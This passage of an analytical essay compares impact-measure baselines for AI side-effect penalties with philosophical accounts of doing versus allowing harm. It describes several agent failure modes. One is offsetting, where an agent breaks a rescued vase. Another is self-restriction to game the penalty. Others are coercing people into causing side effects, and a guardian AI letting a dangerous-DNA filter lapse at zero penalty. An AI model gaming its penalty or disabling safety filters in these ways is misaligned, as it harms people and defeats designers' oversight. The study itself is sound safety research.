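In 2020 a reader raised a related worry with Krakovna. Killing someone by not acting felt different to him from not killing someone by not acting, and he asked whether impact measures could account for the difference. Krakovna answered that they don't consider such judgements. She compared doing nothing with never having been deployed. If someone dies while an agent is not deployed, she said, the agent is not responsible for the death, and the death is not part of its impact on the world. She suspected that the reader's intuition came partly from the word "killing", which already implies responsibility, and asked whether he would still have the same question without that word.

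Bennett had rejected this line of thought 25 years earlier. He argued that a bad event implies nothing about a person's conduct if she doesn't exist or cannot exercise her agency when it happens. But if she is present and could prevent it, her not doing so makes the event a consequence of how she used her agency. The Stanford Encyclopedia quotes him as saying that only "a muddle" could make "I could have prevented it, but I did not" seem much like "I had nothing to do with it".

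The objection applies directly to the comparison with an undeployed agent. An agent that takes the null action may have seen the danger, forecast the result and compared its options before choosing to do nothing, while an undeployed agent has done none of this. The difference remains even without the word "killing", because we can describe it entirely by what each agent knew and could have done.

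Krakovna's reply works as a defence of a more modest aim. In the same discussion she explained that the baseline describes what happens by default, not what should happen. Its purpose is to filter out effects the agent did not cause. A designer can accept this and still think the agent bears some responsibility for what it lets happen. But then a penalty of 0 does not show that the agent is blameless, and the task reward has to include anything the designer wants the agent to prevent. The defence also does not cover Franz's case, because the baseline filters out the death even though he caused it.

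### Defining harm with a default action

Two groups of researchers have tried to define harm precisely enough for a machine to calculate it. Both use causal models, which are sets of equations that specify how each event depends on others, and therefore what would have happened if one event had been different.

Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, measure how much better off a person would have been if the agent had taken some default action:

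harm = the expected value of max(U(default) − U(actual), 0)

U is the person's utility, a number for how well things go by her own preferences, and the expectation is over what might have happened under the default action, given what did happen. The formula has the same structure as relative reachability with truncated difference, but with utility in place of reachability and a default action that the designers choose in place of the null action. The agent maximizes utility minus a weight times harm, just as a penalized agent maximizes reward minus β times the penalty.

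Their main example concerns a disease that kills half of those who go untreated. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and has no effect on the others. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills 20%. With either treatment, 80% survive, but doctors prefer Treatment 1. With no treatment as the default, Treatment 1 harms nobody, because any patient who dies after it would have died anyway. Treatment 2 harms 10% of patients, because half of the 20% it kills would have recovered on their own.

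Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent cannot reliably avoid harm if its objective scores only actions and outcomes. Under fairly weak conditions, there is always some change in the environment after which the agent will choose a needlessly harmful action, even if it retrains in the changed environment. This is a strong argument for comparing the actual world with a counterfactual one, but it doesn't settle which counterfactual to use.

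However, the calculation for Treatment 2 contains Franz's excuse. The treatment kills 20% of patients, but the basic formula ignores half of these deaths because the disease would have caused them. *Quantifying Harm* (2023), by Sander Beckers, Hana Chockler and Joseph Halpern, puts the harm of Treatment 2 at the full 20%, and that of Treatment 1 at 16%, where Richens and colleagues find none. If the two treatments' effects are independent, 16% is the share of patients who die after Treatment 1 but whom Treatment 2 would have cured. A definition that counts a killing as harm even when the victim would have died anyway can thus also count a failure to save as harm.

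### Defining harm with a default utility

Beckers, Chockler and Halpern had set out the underlying definition a year earlier, in *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (2022). Under this definition, an action harms someone if two conditions hold. The outcome must be worse for her than a default utility, a level of well-being she could reasonably expect. And the action, as opposed to some alternative, must have caused this outcome instead of a better one.

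The paper handles pre-emption, where one cause acts before another can, mainly through its definition of cause. This definition lets the modeller imagine the action away while holding some other facts as they actually were. In the paper's example, Batman dies of a heart attack a millisecond before a flaming cannonball hits his body. Without the heart attack, the cannonball would have killed him. But the cannonball did not in fact kill him, and if the modeller holds that fact fixed and removes the heart attack, Batman lives. The heart attack therefore caused his death and harmed him. Franz has no excuse under this definition either. Hans did not in fact torture the man, so the modeller can hold Hans idle, and then the victim survives if Franz abstains. *Graded Causation and Defaults* (2013) adds a ranking of possible worlds by how normal they are, but it also counts the agent who acts first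 as the cause.

Beckers and colleagues describe a military drone that has to decide whether to bomb one of two neighbouring camps. One holds refugees, and the other holds rebels who are about to kill all the refugees. The drone bombs the refugees by mistake. By the paper's definition, the drone harmed them, although they would all have died if it had done nothing. A penalty with the initial inaction baseline would stop counting their deaths once the rebels' attack would have been over.

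Richens and colleagues can reach similar verdicts by a different method. In an appendix, they consider a case in which Alice steals Bob's golf clubs a moment before Eve would have stolen them. They calculate the harm only along the causal path from Alice's theft to Bob's loss, and block the path by which her theft kept Eve from acting. By this measure, Alice harmed Bob.

They object that the rival definition counts too many people as having done harm. Suppose a soldier is drowning while his officer stands on the bank and two enemy sharpshooters watch. One will shoot the soldier if the officer attempts a rescue, and the other will shoot him if the officer does not. The officer stays where he is, and the second sharpshooter kills the soldier. If the modeller holds fixed the fact that the first sharpshooter never fired, a rescue would have succeeded, so the officer's inaction caused the death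 and counts as harm. But the soldier would have died whatever the officer did, so the same step that counts Franz as having done harm also counts someone who could not have prevented the death.

Measuring harm against a default utility can also blur the distinction between doing and allowing. Suppose Alice owes Bob nothing and decides not to give him her golf clubs. Eve then robs him, which she would not have dared to do if he had been holding a club. For Eve's robbery to count as harm, the default must be that nobody robs Bob. But then Alice also harmed him by keeping her clubs. By the same reasoning, an agent that let an arsonist burn an archive would have harmed the archive's users. Beckers and colleagues can accept this result, since they allow omissions to be causes and regard disagreement about the default as a strength of their approach. But it would be a problem for a designer who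 chose an inaction baseline to avoid penalizing omissions.

### Choosing what to hold fixed

Some of this can be applied to the penalty. Suppose, in an invented version of the two-archive town, that an arsonist will burn A unless the agent burns it first. If the agent burns it, the ordinary inaction baseline gives a penalty of 0. If designers instead use the arsonist's actual behavior in the baseline, he does nothing, both archives stay intact, and the penalty rises to 0.5. If the agent stands by while the arsonist burns A, A is burnt in this baseline too, and the penalty is still 0. The change removes Franz's excuse without penalizing a failure to rescue.

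Holding the arsonist idle in the baseline causes trouble when an agent does a small harm to prevent a large one. Suppose the arsonist would burn both archives, and the agent can save B only by burning A first, as a firebreak. The ordinary baseline is "both burnt", so burning A carries no penalty. With the arsonist held idle, the baseline is again "both intact", and the agent receives a penalty of 0.5 for an act that saved B.

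Richens and colleagues show that no single rule about what to hold fixed always gives the intuitive answer. In one of their cases, Alice steals a dollar from Bob, which stops Eve from stealing two. In the other, Eve is about to torture Bob to death, and Alice, who is too far away to stop her, shoots him so that he dies without pain. The two cases have the same causal model, but most people would say that Alice harms Bob in the first, and some philosophers hold that she doesn't in the second. To match both judgements, the modeller has to ignore Alice's effect on Eve in the first case and include it in the second. Beckers and colleagues call an act in such cases a harm, but not a "strict" one, if the alternative would have been worse. Their verdict depends on which alternatives the model includes. When a self-driving car steers into a fence to avoid a worse crash, its manufacturer considers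 two options, the fence and the crash, but the injured driver adds a third, which is alerting him.

Someone therefore has to decide, case by case, what to hold fixed and which alternatives to include. One reason Krakovna gave for keeping judgements about what should happen out of the baseline is that people would usually have to supply them separately for each environment.

Choosing a default action also requires judgement, even when no agent preempts another. Richens and colleagues compare a doctor who fails to give a patient the standard treatment with a passing bystander who also leaves the patient untreated. They take treatment as the doctor's default, so withholding it can count as harm. The bystander has no duty of care, so the default is to do nothing and the harm is zero. Using the null action as the default for every agent treats them all like the bystander, whatever their jobs.

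## Is the agent charged for harm it set in motion earlier or causes through others?

Whether the agent is penalized depends on the baseline. The initial inaction baseline keeps penalizing a difference for as long as it lasts, so the agent has a reason to stop harm it set in motion, but also to undo its own good deeds. The stepwise inaction baseline penalizes each action only once, so the agent has no reason to stop harm it has already set in motion. If the agent causes harm through other people, the penalty also depends on whether the designers' forecast includes those people's reactions.

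### Undoing a rescue

In Vase, the test world with a vase on a conveyor belt, each episode lasts 20 steps and the agent earns its 50 points when it takes the vase off. The designers want it to leave the vase alone after that. Krakovna and colleagues found that an agent penalised using the initial baseline and discounted relative reachability took the vase off for the points, then put the vase back on the belt to break, which they call offsetting. This agent scored 0, while an agent with no penalty scored 0.98.

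The agent offsets its rescue of the vase because the vase breaks in the baseline. With discounting, the rescue carries a small penalty, which the initial baseline applies again at every step while the vase stays whole. Breaking the vase makes the agent's world match the baseline and ends the penalty, and the agent keeps the points it has already earned.

Suppose that, in the invented two-archive town, the agent earns a reward for putting out a fire that somebody else started at archive A. With γ at 0.99, the initial baseline gives a penalty of about 0.005 for each step that A survives. If β is 10, the agent loses 5 points over 100 steps, and it can avoid nearly all of this loss by burning A itself. With the stepwise baseline, the agent receives the small penalty for the rescue only once. If it then burns A, it receives a penalty of about 0.5, because both archives would have survived if it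 had done nothing at that step.

In Vase, every penalty with the stepwise baseline avoided offsetting. Undiscounted relative reachability with truncated difference also avoided it under the initial baseline, because the agent receives no penalty for taking the vase off the belt and so has nothing to offset. But an undiscounted measure does not register reversible changes, and Krakovna and colleagues conclude that designers who want to penalize those as well need the stepwise baseline.

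The offsetting agent has a poor moral excuse. If a man pulls a drowning swimmer out of the water and then throws her back in, he starts a new harmful sequence in Foot's sense. The fact that she would have drowned without the rescue does not excuse him.

An agent could also arrange the undoing in advance. Alex Turner, lead author of *Conservative Agency*, who writes online as TurnTrout, imagines a device that saves the vase and then puts it back, all at the press of one button. The stepwise baseline would compare only pressing the button with not pressing it, and the vase ends up broken either way. He saw no clean way to rule this out. If designers penalized each part of a plan separately, an agent might be unable to build a self-driving car to take someone to work, because every movement of the car would count. He raised the problem in a list of requirements for impact measures, but he no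 longer endorses grading measures against such a list.

### Delayed harm

A simple comparison with the stepwise baseline misses delayed harm. If the agent puts a vase on a conveyor belt, the vase is still whole one step later. When the vase later breaks, it would have broken even if the agent had done nothing at that step, so the comparison never penalizes the agent.

An inaction rollout closes this gap. Designers forecast what would follow from the actual state and from the baseline state if the agent did nothing from then on, and compare the two forecasts. Krakovna and colleagues replace the reachability of each state s with a weighted average over the forecast:

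rollout value = (1 − γ) × the sum, over k = 0, 1, 2, …, of γ^k × (reachability of s after k steps of doing nothing)

The agent then receives the penalty when it puts the vase on the belt, because the vase breaks in one forecast and survives in the other. Turner and colleagues use a simpler version that compares the forecasts at a single future step, but it misses anything that happens after that step.

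The weights reduce the penalty for slow harm. Suppose the agent lights a fuse that will burn archive A after n steps unless somebody puts it out. If reachability is undiscounted and only the condition of the archives counts, the penalty is 0.5 × γ^n. At γ = 0.99, this is 0.45 for a fuse of 10 steps, 0.18 for 100 steps and 0.003 for 500. Few people would think a killing is easier to justify because the poison worked slowly. Designers can shrink the effect by moving γ closer to 1, but a patient enough agent could still reduce its penalty by using a longer fuse.

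### The open door and the red light

In 2020 Krakovna described two examples in which rollouts detect the delayed harm but still leave the agent with no reason to prevent it. In one, the agent must open the front door to go to the store. When it opens the door, it receives a penalty for whatever the open door may lead to, such as strangers walking in. At the next step the door is already open in the baseline, so the agent gains nothing by closing it. With the initial baseline, the door stays shut throughout, so the agent can end the penalty by closing the door on its way out. This is also offsetting, but of a kind the designers want.

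In the other example, the agent drives along a straight road from A to B and receives its reward on reaching B. Along the road, a pedestrian is crossing at a red light. The car holds its speed after accelerating, so if the agent then takes the null action, the car runs the light and hits the pedestrian.

| What the agent does | Stepwise baseline with rollouts | Initial baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerates away from A | Penalty, because the forecast ends in a death | No penalty for the death yet |
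| Does nothing at the light and hits the pedestrian | 0 | Penalty, because the pedestrian is alive in the baseline |
| Brakes at the light instead | No refund, and perhaps a further penalty for stopping | No penalty for a death |

With the stepwise baseline, no penalty weight produces a safe journey. If β is high enough, the agent never leaves A. If β is lower, it sets off, and by the time it reaches the light it has already been penalized for the death. Running the light adds no further penalty and stopping takes time, so the agent doesn't stop.

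The agent's penalty does not fall when it prevents harm it set in motion earlier, because truncated difference gives it as little credit for saving a pedestrian from its own car as for putting out a stranger's fire.

Quinn would probably say that the agent kills the pedestrian at the light. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes his case of a passenger on a train heading towards a person tied to the track. The passenger could stop the train but lets it run on, because he wants to reach some drowning people and save them. Quinn counts this as killing because the train's motion serves the passenger's purpose. If the passenger had some other reason for not stopping the train, and would not have minded if somebody else had stopped it, Quinn would say he only let the person die. The driving agent is like the passenger who wants to reach the drowning people, because it lets the car run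 on in order to reach B.

### The poisoner

Philosophers call the driver's situation "letting oneself do harm". In the standard example, a woman put poison in a teapot this morning, and her victim will drink from it this afternoon unless she warns him. If she says nothing, her silence allows her earlier act to become a killing, but the silence is not itself a killing.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, Ingmar Persson thinks defenders of the moral distinction must choose between two ways of treating her. A "present-self focus" puts the most weight on what a person does now, and so treats the silence as allowing. A "self-other divide" puts special weight on everything a person does, including past actions, and so treats her victim differently from a stranger in danger. Persson objects to both, because he finds it mysterious that the present moment should matter so much and thinks it is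 morally self-indulgent to care more about one's own violations of people's rights than about everyone else's.

The stepwise baseline resembles the present-self focus because it penalizes the agent only for its latest action. The initial baseline resembles the self-other divide because it separates everything the agent has caused since the start from everything else.

Jason Hanna's *Doing, Allowing, and the Moral Relevance of the Past* (2015) asks how it affects a person's obligations if letting someone die would make it true that she had killed him. The Stanford Encyclopedia reports two verdicts from his work, both about a woman who has poisoned some tea. In the first case, she can either warn the one person about to drink it or save five strangers from drowning. It seems that she must warn her victim, although in an ordinary rescue she should save the five, so letting oneself have killed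 differs from merely letting die. In the second case, five people are about to drink the tea, and she can reach them in time only by driving over an unconscious man on a mountain path. It seems that she must not do so. This suggests that letting oneself have killed also differs from killing, since someone who must kill either one person or five should kill the one.

Each baseline matches one of these verdicts. The table's entries hold for truncated difference, undiscounted reachability, and an agent that was already at work before it poisoned the tea.

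| Choice | Common verdict | Stepwise baseline | Initial baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warn its own victim, or save five strangers | Warn the victim | No penalty either way | Penalty only for leaving the victim |
| Kill a bystander to warn five of its own victims, or let the five die | Let the five die | Penalty only for killing the bystander | Larger penalty for letting the five die |

With the initial baseline, the agent in the mountain case is causing either one death or five. If each person counts as an archive does in the invented town, the penalties are 0.5 and about 0.97, so the agent drives over the bystander. In the drowning case it warns its victim, but it gives the strangers too little weight. Their deaths are in the baseline and add no penalty, so even if there were only a 1% chance that the tea was poisoned, the agent would warn the victim rather than save five people who were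 certain to drown.

In *Letting Climate Change* (2021), Unruh defends a position between the two baselines. She counts the poisoner's silence as allowing harm, but argues that people have special obligations to those they have wronged. These obligations are strong enough to put one's own victims before strangers, but too weak to justify killing a bystander.

Hanna had considered this explanation and rejected it because it seems to leave out future victims. He imagines a woman who will become a violent sleepwalker unless she buys an expensive drug. She ought to buy it even if donating the money would prevent more harm, but she hasn't wronged anyone yet. Unruh replies that people can also have obligations to those they can foresee wronging, which is why someone prone to drunk driving should order a cab before going out. She extends the obligation to people who cause harm blamelessly, such as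 someone who poisons the tea because somebody mislabelled the arsenic. This matters for AI agents because they can cause harmful side effects without malice.

Designers could approximate Unruh's view by adding the two penalties and giving the stepwise one more weight. The agent would then be penalized most for harming someone now, and less for failing to stop harm it had already set in motion. But the right weights would vary from case to case, and the initial penalty would bring back some of the incentive to offset. Unruh's position is also hard to keep stable philosophically. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Doing vs. Allowing Harm*, Hanna argues that the promising reasons for treating letting oneself have killed as worse than letting die seem to make it as bad as killing, and vice versa.

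Another of Hanna's cases, which Unruh discusses, shows how the stepwise baseline handles a change of mind. A man started a threat to five people last week. He can save them by pressing a button, but this will kill someone else. He presses it, and can now press a second button that will cancel both effects, so that the five die and the other person lives. Hanna suggests that if it was wrong to press the first button, he must press the second, because it would be odd to forbid him to start something and then let him continue it. Unruh says Hanna may be right, but that one could also argue that the five are now safe and the man may not put them back in danger. She leaves the case unsettled. The stepwise baseline penalizes him for pressing the first button and, once he has pressed it, for pressing the second.

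### Rewarding a task that stays done

Krakovna proposes keeping the initial baseline and dealing with bad offsetting through the task reward. In Vase, the designers would reward the agent in every state where the vase is intact, instead of giving it 50 points for taking the vase off the belt. The agent would then lose future reward if it broke the vase. In the driving example, the initial baseline would still give the agent a reason to brake. Krakovna thinks it is reasonable to leave the task reward to the designers, who can't be expected to list everything the agent should not do but do have to say what the task is.

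The repair protects only what the task reward covers. If the agent happened to save a second vase that wasn't part of its task, a discounted penalty would still favour breaking it.

When designers cannot reward the agent for keeping the task done, Krakovna suggests restarting the initial baseline each time the agent earns a reward. After the agent is rewarded for taking the vase off the belt, the vase is safe in the new baseline, so putting it back counts as breaking it. This works only if rewards are rare and mark real completion of the task. It also requires inaction rollouts at each restart. Without them, an agent that left its front door open would get a new baseline on reaching the store, and the door would be open in that baseline too.

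Stuart Armstrong, in *Dynamic inconsistency of the inaction and initial state baseline* (2020), argues that an agent with the stepwise baseline is dynamically inconsistent, meaning that its preferences differ from those of its future self. His test is whether the agent would give up some reward now to restrict its later choices. In his example, a robot earns a reward for reaching a blue button, and an attainable utility penalty tracks how well it could reach a red one. The direct route to the blue button takes 8 steps but adds to the penalty by changing the robot's distance from the red button on the way. A detour of 46 steps has a lower penalty but delays the reward.

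The robot does better than it would on either route if it can first block itself from moving south, towards the red button, for a number of turns. It takes one penalty for the lost ability and then walks straight to the blue button without further penalty. Pressing the red button was never its goal, so the restriction prevents nothing it would have done and changes only its abilities as the formula measures them.

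Armstrong says that the same trick works with the initial and starting-state baselines, and he later traced the problem to penalties that depend on the best the agent could do. Reachability is defined this way, so relative reachability is vulnerable to the same problem. Unruh describes a human parallel in which the man with two buttons can disable the second before he presses the first. Whether he may disable it depends on whether he would later be obliged to press it. The penalty formula counts only the options he loses, not whether he would have that obligation.

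### Harm through other people

Some effects of an action depend on what other people decide to do. TurnTrout lists several ways a person can cause a forest fire: lighting it, persuading someone else to light it, inciting someone without meaning to, setting off a chain of events that convinces someone to light it, or starting it through a butterfly effect. In every case the fire happens if the person acts and doesn't happen otherwise, so a comparison with inaction counts all five the same.

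If the penalty covers everything people do in response to the agent, the agent has a reason to stop them from doing things. TurnTrout calls such an agent clingy. If the penalty covers nothing people do, the agent can get them to cause the effects it wants, which he calls scapegoating.

His proposed solution resembles the stepwise baseline. At each step, the agent forecasts what will happen if it takes its next planned action and then stops, and what will happen if it stops just before that action. It is penalized for an effect that appears only in the first forecast and also occurs at the forecast time in the final outcome. Because of the second condition, an agent that pushes a vase off a table and then catches it is not penalized for breaking the vase. The proposal assumes that the agent can identify every other agent and predict them all perfectly, and it does not penalize the agent for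 the effects of people's own actions.

This removes the clinginess, but TurnTrout accepts that it allows scapegoating, because an agent could threaten people, or coerce them more directly, into causing side effects for it. He suspects that the trade-off between clinginess and scapegoating is fundamental. Making the agent responsible for every side effect encourages it to limit people's autonomy, while excusing it from the effects of their actions assumes that it cannot corrupt them. An agent that can delegate to other artificial agents may likewise be able to have them cause effects it would otherwise be penalized for.

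The penalty in Krakovna and colleagues' paper treats people as part of the environment, so how much of their behaviour the agent is penalized for depends on the rollout. Suppose the agent hands matches to an arsonist, who burns archive A some steps later. If the rollout predicts the arsonist's reaction, the agent is penalized when it hands over the matches, much as if it had lit a fuse. If the rollout leaves out people's reactions, there is no penalty. But a rollout that predicts everything also penalizes an agent for publishing an honest history of the archive if some reader will be angry enough to burn it. With the initial baseline, the agent would then have a reason to follow that reader to prevent the fire.

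Moral judgement usually separates these cases by how freely the other person chose and what the first person intended. Foot's example of a judge and a riot shows how much another person's choice can matter. The judge can frame and execute an innocent man, or refuse and let rioters kill five people. Foot says he must refuse, and that he only allows the five deaths. A penalty with an inaction baseline also wouldn't count those deaths against him, because the rioters would kill the five if he did nothing. But if one of his earlier rulings had provoked the riot, a penalty based on a full forecast would have counted the deaths against that ruling as though he had killed the five himself, even if the ruling was fair and the rioters chose freely to kill.

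TurnTrout asked how a formula could distinguish, without relying on human values, between a person who breaks a vase at gunpoint and one who decides to break it after the agent has done something harmless. He had no answer, but guessed that a better method might use something like the Shapley value. This game-theory rule divides a joint result among the players by averaging what each one adds over every order in which they could join. In the two-archive town, if two agents each started a fire big enough to destroy archive A, the rule could split the penalty so that each got 0.25, while the ordinary inaction baseline would give both 0. The agent would also get 0.25 if A burnt only because the agent supplied the matches and a person freely chose to strike them. But its share would be the same if it had forced the person to strike them at gunpoint, since the fire would again have needed them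 both.

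## What counts as doing nothing when the agent is already protecting someone?

What counts as doing nothing depends on how designers define the null action and on what the agent's equipment does when the agent isn't controlling it. Under the stepwise inaction baseline, the null action has a penalty of zero, whatever follows from it. This is reasonable for a robot standing beside a shelf, which harms nobody when it is switched off, but much less reasonable for an agent that is steering a car or holding back a danger, because people may be harmed as soon as the agent stops.

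### The winding road

Krakovna and colleagues acknowledge this problem and give the example of an agent driving on a winding road. At any point, the null action would lead to a crash, so the agent gets no penalty for spilling coffee in the car.

An inaction rollout restores only a little of this penalty. Suppose the car would crash five steps after the agent stopped steering. The coffee cup then stays full for only five steps of the baseline forecast, and those steps carry about a twentieth of the total weight at γ = 0.99. The penalty for spilling the coffee is therefore about a twentieth of what it would be in a parked car. The agent also gets no penalty for letting go of the wheel, because that is the null action.

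Krakovna and colleagues suggest a better default, such as following the road, but say that such a default can be hard to define without referring to a particular task.

Krakovna had argued that the natural way to isolate one agent's effect on a person is to compare the agent's action with doing nothing. If one stranger on a crowded bus steps on a passenger's foot and another steals his wallet, this comparison attributes to each stranger only the harm he did. In a later discussion, Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, replied that the stepwise version gives a strange result for driving. If all the other drivers fell unconscious, there would be many accidents and a huge traffic jam, so by this measure they have an enormous effect on a person just by continuing to drive. He thought people instead compare an agent's behaviour with what they expected it to do. Normal driving then has almost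 no impact, while a driver who passes out and causes an accident has a large one.

Krakovna agreed that the stepwise baseline has problems, and pointed out that under the initial inaction baseline the other driver would never have left the garage. Shah answered that the roads would then always be empty, so other drivers would count as having an impact on him because he couldn't drive at 120 miles an hour. Krakovna objected that Shah's baseline needs a lot of information from people, whose expectations are subjective and sometimes contradictory. Shah accepted that he saw no clear way to write it in code. He had meant it to predict what people would call impactful, and had no strong opinion about which baseline would best prevent catastrophes.

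### Killing by keeping still

A driver who lets go of the wheel can attribute the harm to the moving car, but in Bennett's case of a man sitting on a woman's chest, nothing is moving. A robot in his place would get no penalty for keeping still, even though any movement would let her breathe. Under absolute difference, it would even be penalized for standing up, because that would preserve a possible future that the baseline lacks. A rollout would detect the danger if the robot had sat down on her itself, but not if someone had lowered it onto her while it was switched off.

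Bennett's account of doing and allowing in *Negation and Abstention* gives the ordinary verdict here. He compares two cases in which a vehicle rolls off a cliff. In Push, the agent pushes a stationary vehicle. In Stayback, the vehicle is already rolling, and the agent doesn't put a rock in its path. Bennett looks for the least informative fact about the agent's conduct that would complete a causal explanation of the crash. In Push, that fact is that the agent pushed the vehicle, which rules out nearly everything else he could have done. In Stayback, it is that he didn't move the rock into place, which rules out very little. Put simply, a person does harm if most of the ways she could have moved would not have led to it, and allows harm if most of them would have. The man on the chest does harm, because almost any movement would have saved the victim.

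This account suggests a different baseline, the average over all the actions available to the agent:

penalty = (1/|S|) × the sum, over all states s, of max(average R(after each available action; s) − R(current; s), 0)

Suppose a robot has ten possible actions, one of which is keeping still, and there are only two states, in which a person is either alive or dead. Reachability is undiscounted, and the robot could still kill her later if she survives, so "dead" is always reachable. If the robot is on her chest, nine of the ten actions save her, so the average reachability of "alive" is 0.9. Keeping still reduces that to 0, and the penalty, averaged over the two states, is 0.45. If she is drowning and only one action, throwing a rope, would save her, the penalty for not throwing it is 0.05. Averaging over actions comes closer to the usual moral principle than the null-action baseline does,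 because the agent needs some justification for allowing harm, but much less than for doing it.

Quinn's two immobility cases count against both Bennett's account and this baseline. In the first, dust will settle and close an electric circuit if Henry keeps still, setting off an explosion that kills Bill, and any movement will prevent it. In the second, any movement will trigger a motion detector and kill Bill, but Bill will live if Henry keeps still. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Henry seems to be allowed to keep still in the dust case if he must do so to save five other people, but not to set off the motion detector to save five. Bennett's account reverses the classification these judgments suggest, so that Henry does harm by keeping still in the dust case and allows harm by moving in the motion detector case.

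With a robot in each person's place, the penalties are:

| Case | Usual verdict | Null-action baseline | Average over ten actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps still on a person's chest | Does harm | 0 | 0.45 |
| Doesn't throw a rope to a drowning person | Allows harm | 0 | 0.05 |
| Keeps still while the dust settles | Allows harm | 0 | 0.45 |
| Moves and triggers the detector | Does harm | 0.5 | 0.05 |

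The null-action baseline fails only on the chest, while the average fails in both of Quinn's cases. The average's failure with the motion detector is more dangerous than its failure with the chest, because an agent surrounded by hazards would get almost no penalty for setting one off.

Neither baseline could give the usual verdict on both the chest case and the dust case. In each, the victim dies if the robot keeps still and survives if it does anything else. A reachability penalty depends only on where each action leads, so it must treat the two cases alike. They seem to differ in how the victim dies, because the robot's weight crushes the victim in the chest case, while in the dust case the robot merely fails to disturb some dust. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes a theory by the philosopher Fiona Woollard that could use this difference. On her view, an agent does harm if an unbroken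 sequence of substantial facts leads from the agent to the victim. A substantial fact is one suited to being part of a causal sequence.

Bennett denies that Henry merely allows the explosion in the dust case. He thinks people associate stillness with allowing because, in most real situations, keeping still is one of many ways to get the same result, and cases where only stillness produces it are hard to construct.

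Even if Bennett is right about Henry, applying his test of "most of the ways she could have moved" requires a way to compare sets of possible movements. Woollard argues in *Most Ways I could Move* that Bennett's own method can make one set both larger and smaller than another, and she offers a mathematical alternative. She also describes an almost paralysed man who can only leave his finger where it is, press it down, or press it down further. Either press calls the nurse, so calling the nurse seems to count as an omission on Bennett's account. Woollard thinks closer attention to what makes a movement "possible" can solve this.

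An AI agent that chooses from a short list of commands resembles this man. If designers list only "throw the rope" and "don't throw it", the penalty for letting the person drown rises from 0.05 to 0.25. If they list a hundred commands, only one of which throws the rope, the penalty falls to 0.005. With the average baseline, designers don't have to choose a null action, but their list of commands affects the penalty much as that choice would.

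### Removing a barrier

An agent can also stop protecting someone by acting, such as by pulling away a safety net while the person is falling towards it. Philosophers call these safety-net cases, and disagree about whether the agent does harm or allows it. Most people interpret Foot as holding that removing a barrier only allows harm, because it enables a harmful sequence. Quinn's account counts pulling away the net as doing harm, because the agent's most direct contribution to the harm is an action. According to *The Doctrine of Doing and Allowing I*, Quinn suggests that some active withdrawals of aid may need "special amendments", but never explains them. Bennett also counts removing a barrier as making the result happen, as in his example of an agent who kicks away a rock that would have stopped a rolling vehicle.

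Jonathan Schaffer points out that in many guns, pulling the trigger fires the bullet essentially by removing a barrier, so it is hard to treat every such removal as allowing harm. Treating every removal of a barrier as doing harm is awkward too. In one of the Stanford Encyclopedia's examples, a person learns that his accountant has misunderstood him and is about to give 10% of his income to save lives in a poor village, so he phones to stop the payment. He seems clearly to be allowing harm, even though he performed an act.

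Jeff McMahan, in *Killing, letting die, and withdrawing aid*, examines the removal of life-supporting aid or protection. In his main example, somebody jumps from a burning building towards a net that a firefighter has placed below. If the jumper's enemy takes the net away, McMahan says the enemy kills him. If the firefighter moves the net to catch two other people, he says the firefighter merely lets the jumper die. McMahan's classification depends on three questions:

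- Did the person removing the barrier provide it?
- Does it need continued effort from that person, or does it sustain itself?
- Is it already working?

Removing a barrier counts as allowing harm only if the person removing it also provided it, and it either needs further action from them or is not yet working. The firefighter meets these conditions because he provided the net and it hasn't caught anyone yet.

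Samuel Rickless defends the view that removing the net only allows harm, and suggests that the enemy's malice distorts people's judgement. *The Doctrine of Doing and Allowing I* responds with two cases that share a motive. In both, a man takes the net to save his wife from another burning building. He seems to allow the jumper's death if the net is his own, but to do harm if it belongs to the jumper, so ownership appears to matter even without malice.

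McMahan allows that aid may fail to count as self-sustaining, even if it needs no further action, when it uses resources that properly belong to the provider. *McMahan on the Withdrawal of Life-Prolonging Aid* (2005) objects that these are resources the provider may rightfully use, so his classification already contains a judgement about what is permissible. It would then be circular to argue that a withdrawal is permissible because it is letting die rather than killing.

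The article's own test almost matches the null action because, like Donagan's, it depends on what would have happened if the person had been unable to act. The article applies this test to Tony Bland, who was in a persistent vegetative state. Doctors removed his feeding tube with the permission of Britain's Law Lords, who regarded this as letting him die. The article says that removing the tube caused his death, whereas not replacing an empty food bag would have let him die. But it denies that this difference matters morally, and calls it absurd to forbid withdrawing aid that nobody had to provide in the first place.

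### A filter on dangerous DNA orders

A guardian AI could stop protecting people in either of these ways. Suppose companies make DNA to order and the AI runs a filter that blocks dangerous sequences. A customer has ordered one and will use it to start an epidemic if it arrives. The only two states are "no epidemic" and "epidemic", which is permanent. The forecast includes the customer's plans, reachability is undiscounted, and any delay is too short to affect the penalty.

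If the filter would keep running without the AI, switching it off has a penalty of 0.5, because the baseline contains no epidemic. The penalty is also 0.5 if the AI disables a filter that another organisation built and runs. But if orders go through unless the AI checks each one, the AI can let the filter lapse by taking the null action, with a penalty of 0. Deleting the filter just as an order arrives also has a penalty of 0, because the order would have gone through anyway. Franz, the torturer, had the excuse that a colleague would have taken his place, whereas the AI is excused because it would itself have let the order through by doing nothing.

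The table compares these penalties with the three philosophers' accounts. It assumes that the AI provided its own filter, that the filter is already holding back the order, and that a filter able to run without the AI doesn't use the AI's resources.

| What the AI does | Penalty | Foot | Quinn | McMahan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switches off its own filter, which would have kept running | 0.5 | Allows | Does | Does |
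| Takes the null action and lets its own filter lapse | 0 | Allows | Allows | Allows |
| Deletes its own filter, which would have lapsed anyway | 0 | Allows | Does | Allows |
| Disables another organisation's filter | 0.5 | Allows | Does | Does |

All three philosophers would agree about the lapse. In Quinn's example, a man who usually refuels his elderly neighbour's furnace rushes off one day to save some friends, and the neighbour dies of cold. Quinn says the man allows the death.

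The penalties follow McMahan's verdicts in every row, but only because his second question resembles the comparison with the null action. The penalty does not depend on who provided the barrier. If an organisation builds a filter, puts the AI in charge of keeping it running, and the AI deletes it, the penalty is 0, just as for a filter the AI built, although McMahan's first question could make this a case of doing harm. His third question also has little effect on the penalty. If the AI switches off its own self-running filter ten steps before the dangerous order arrives, McMahan would say the AI allows the epidemic, because the filter was not yet working against that order. With a rollout at γ = 0.99, the penalty is still about 0.45.

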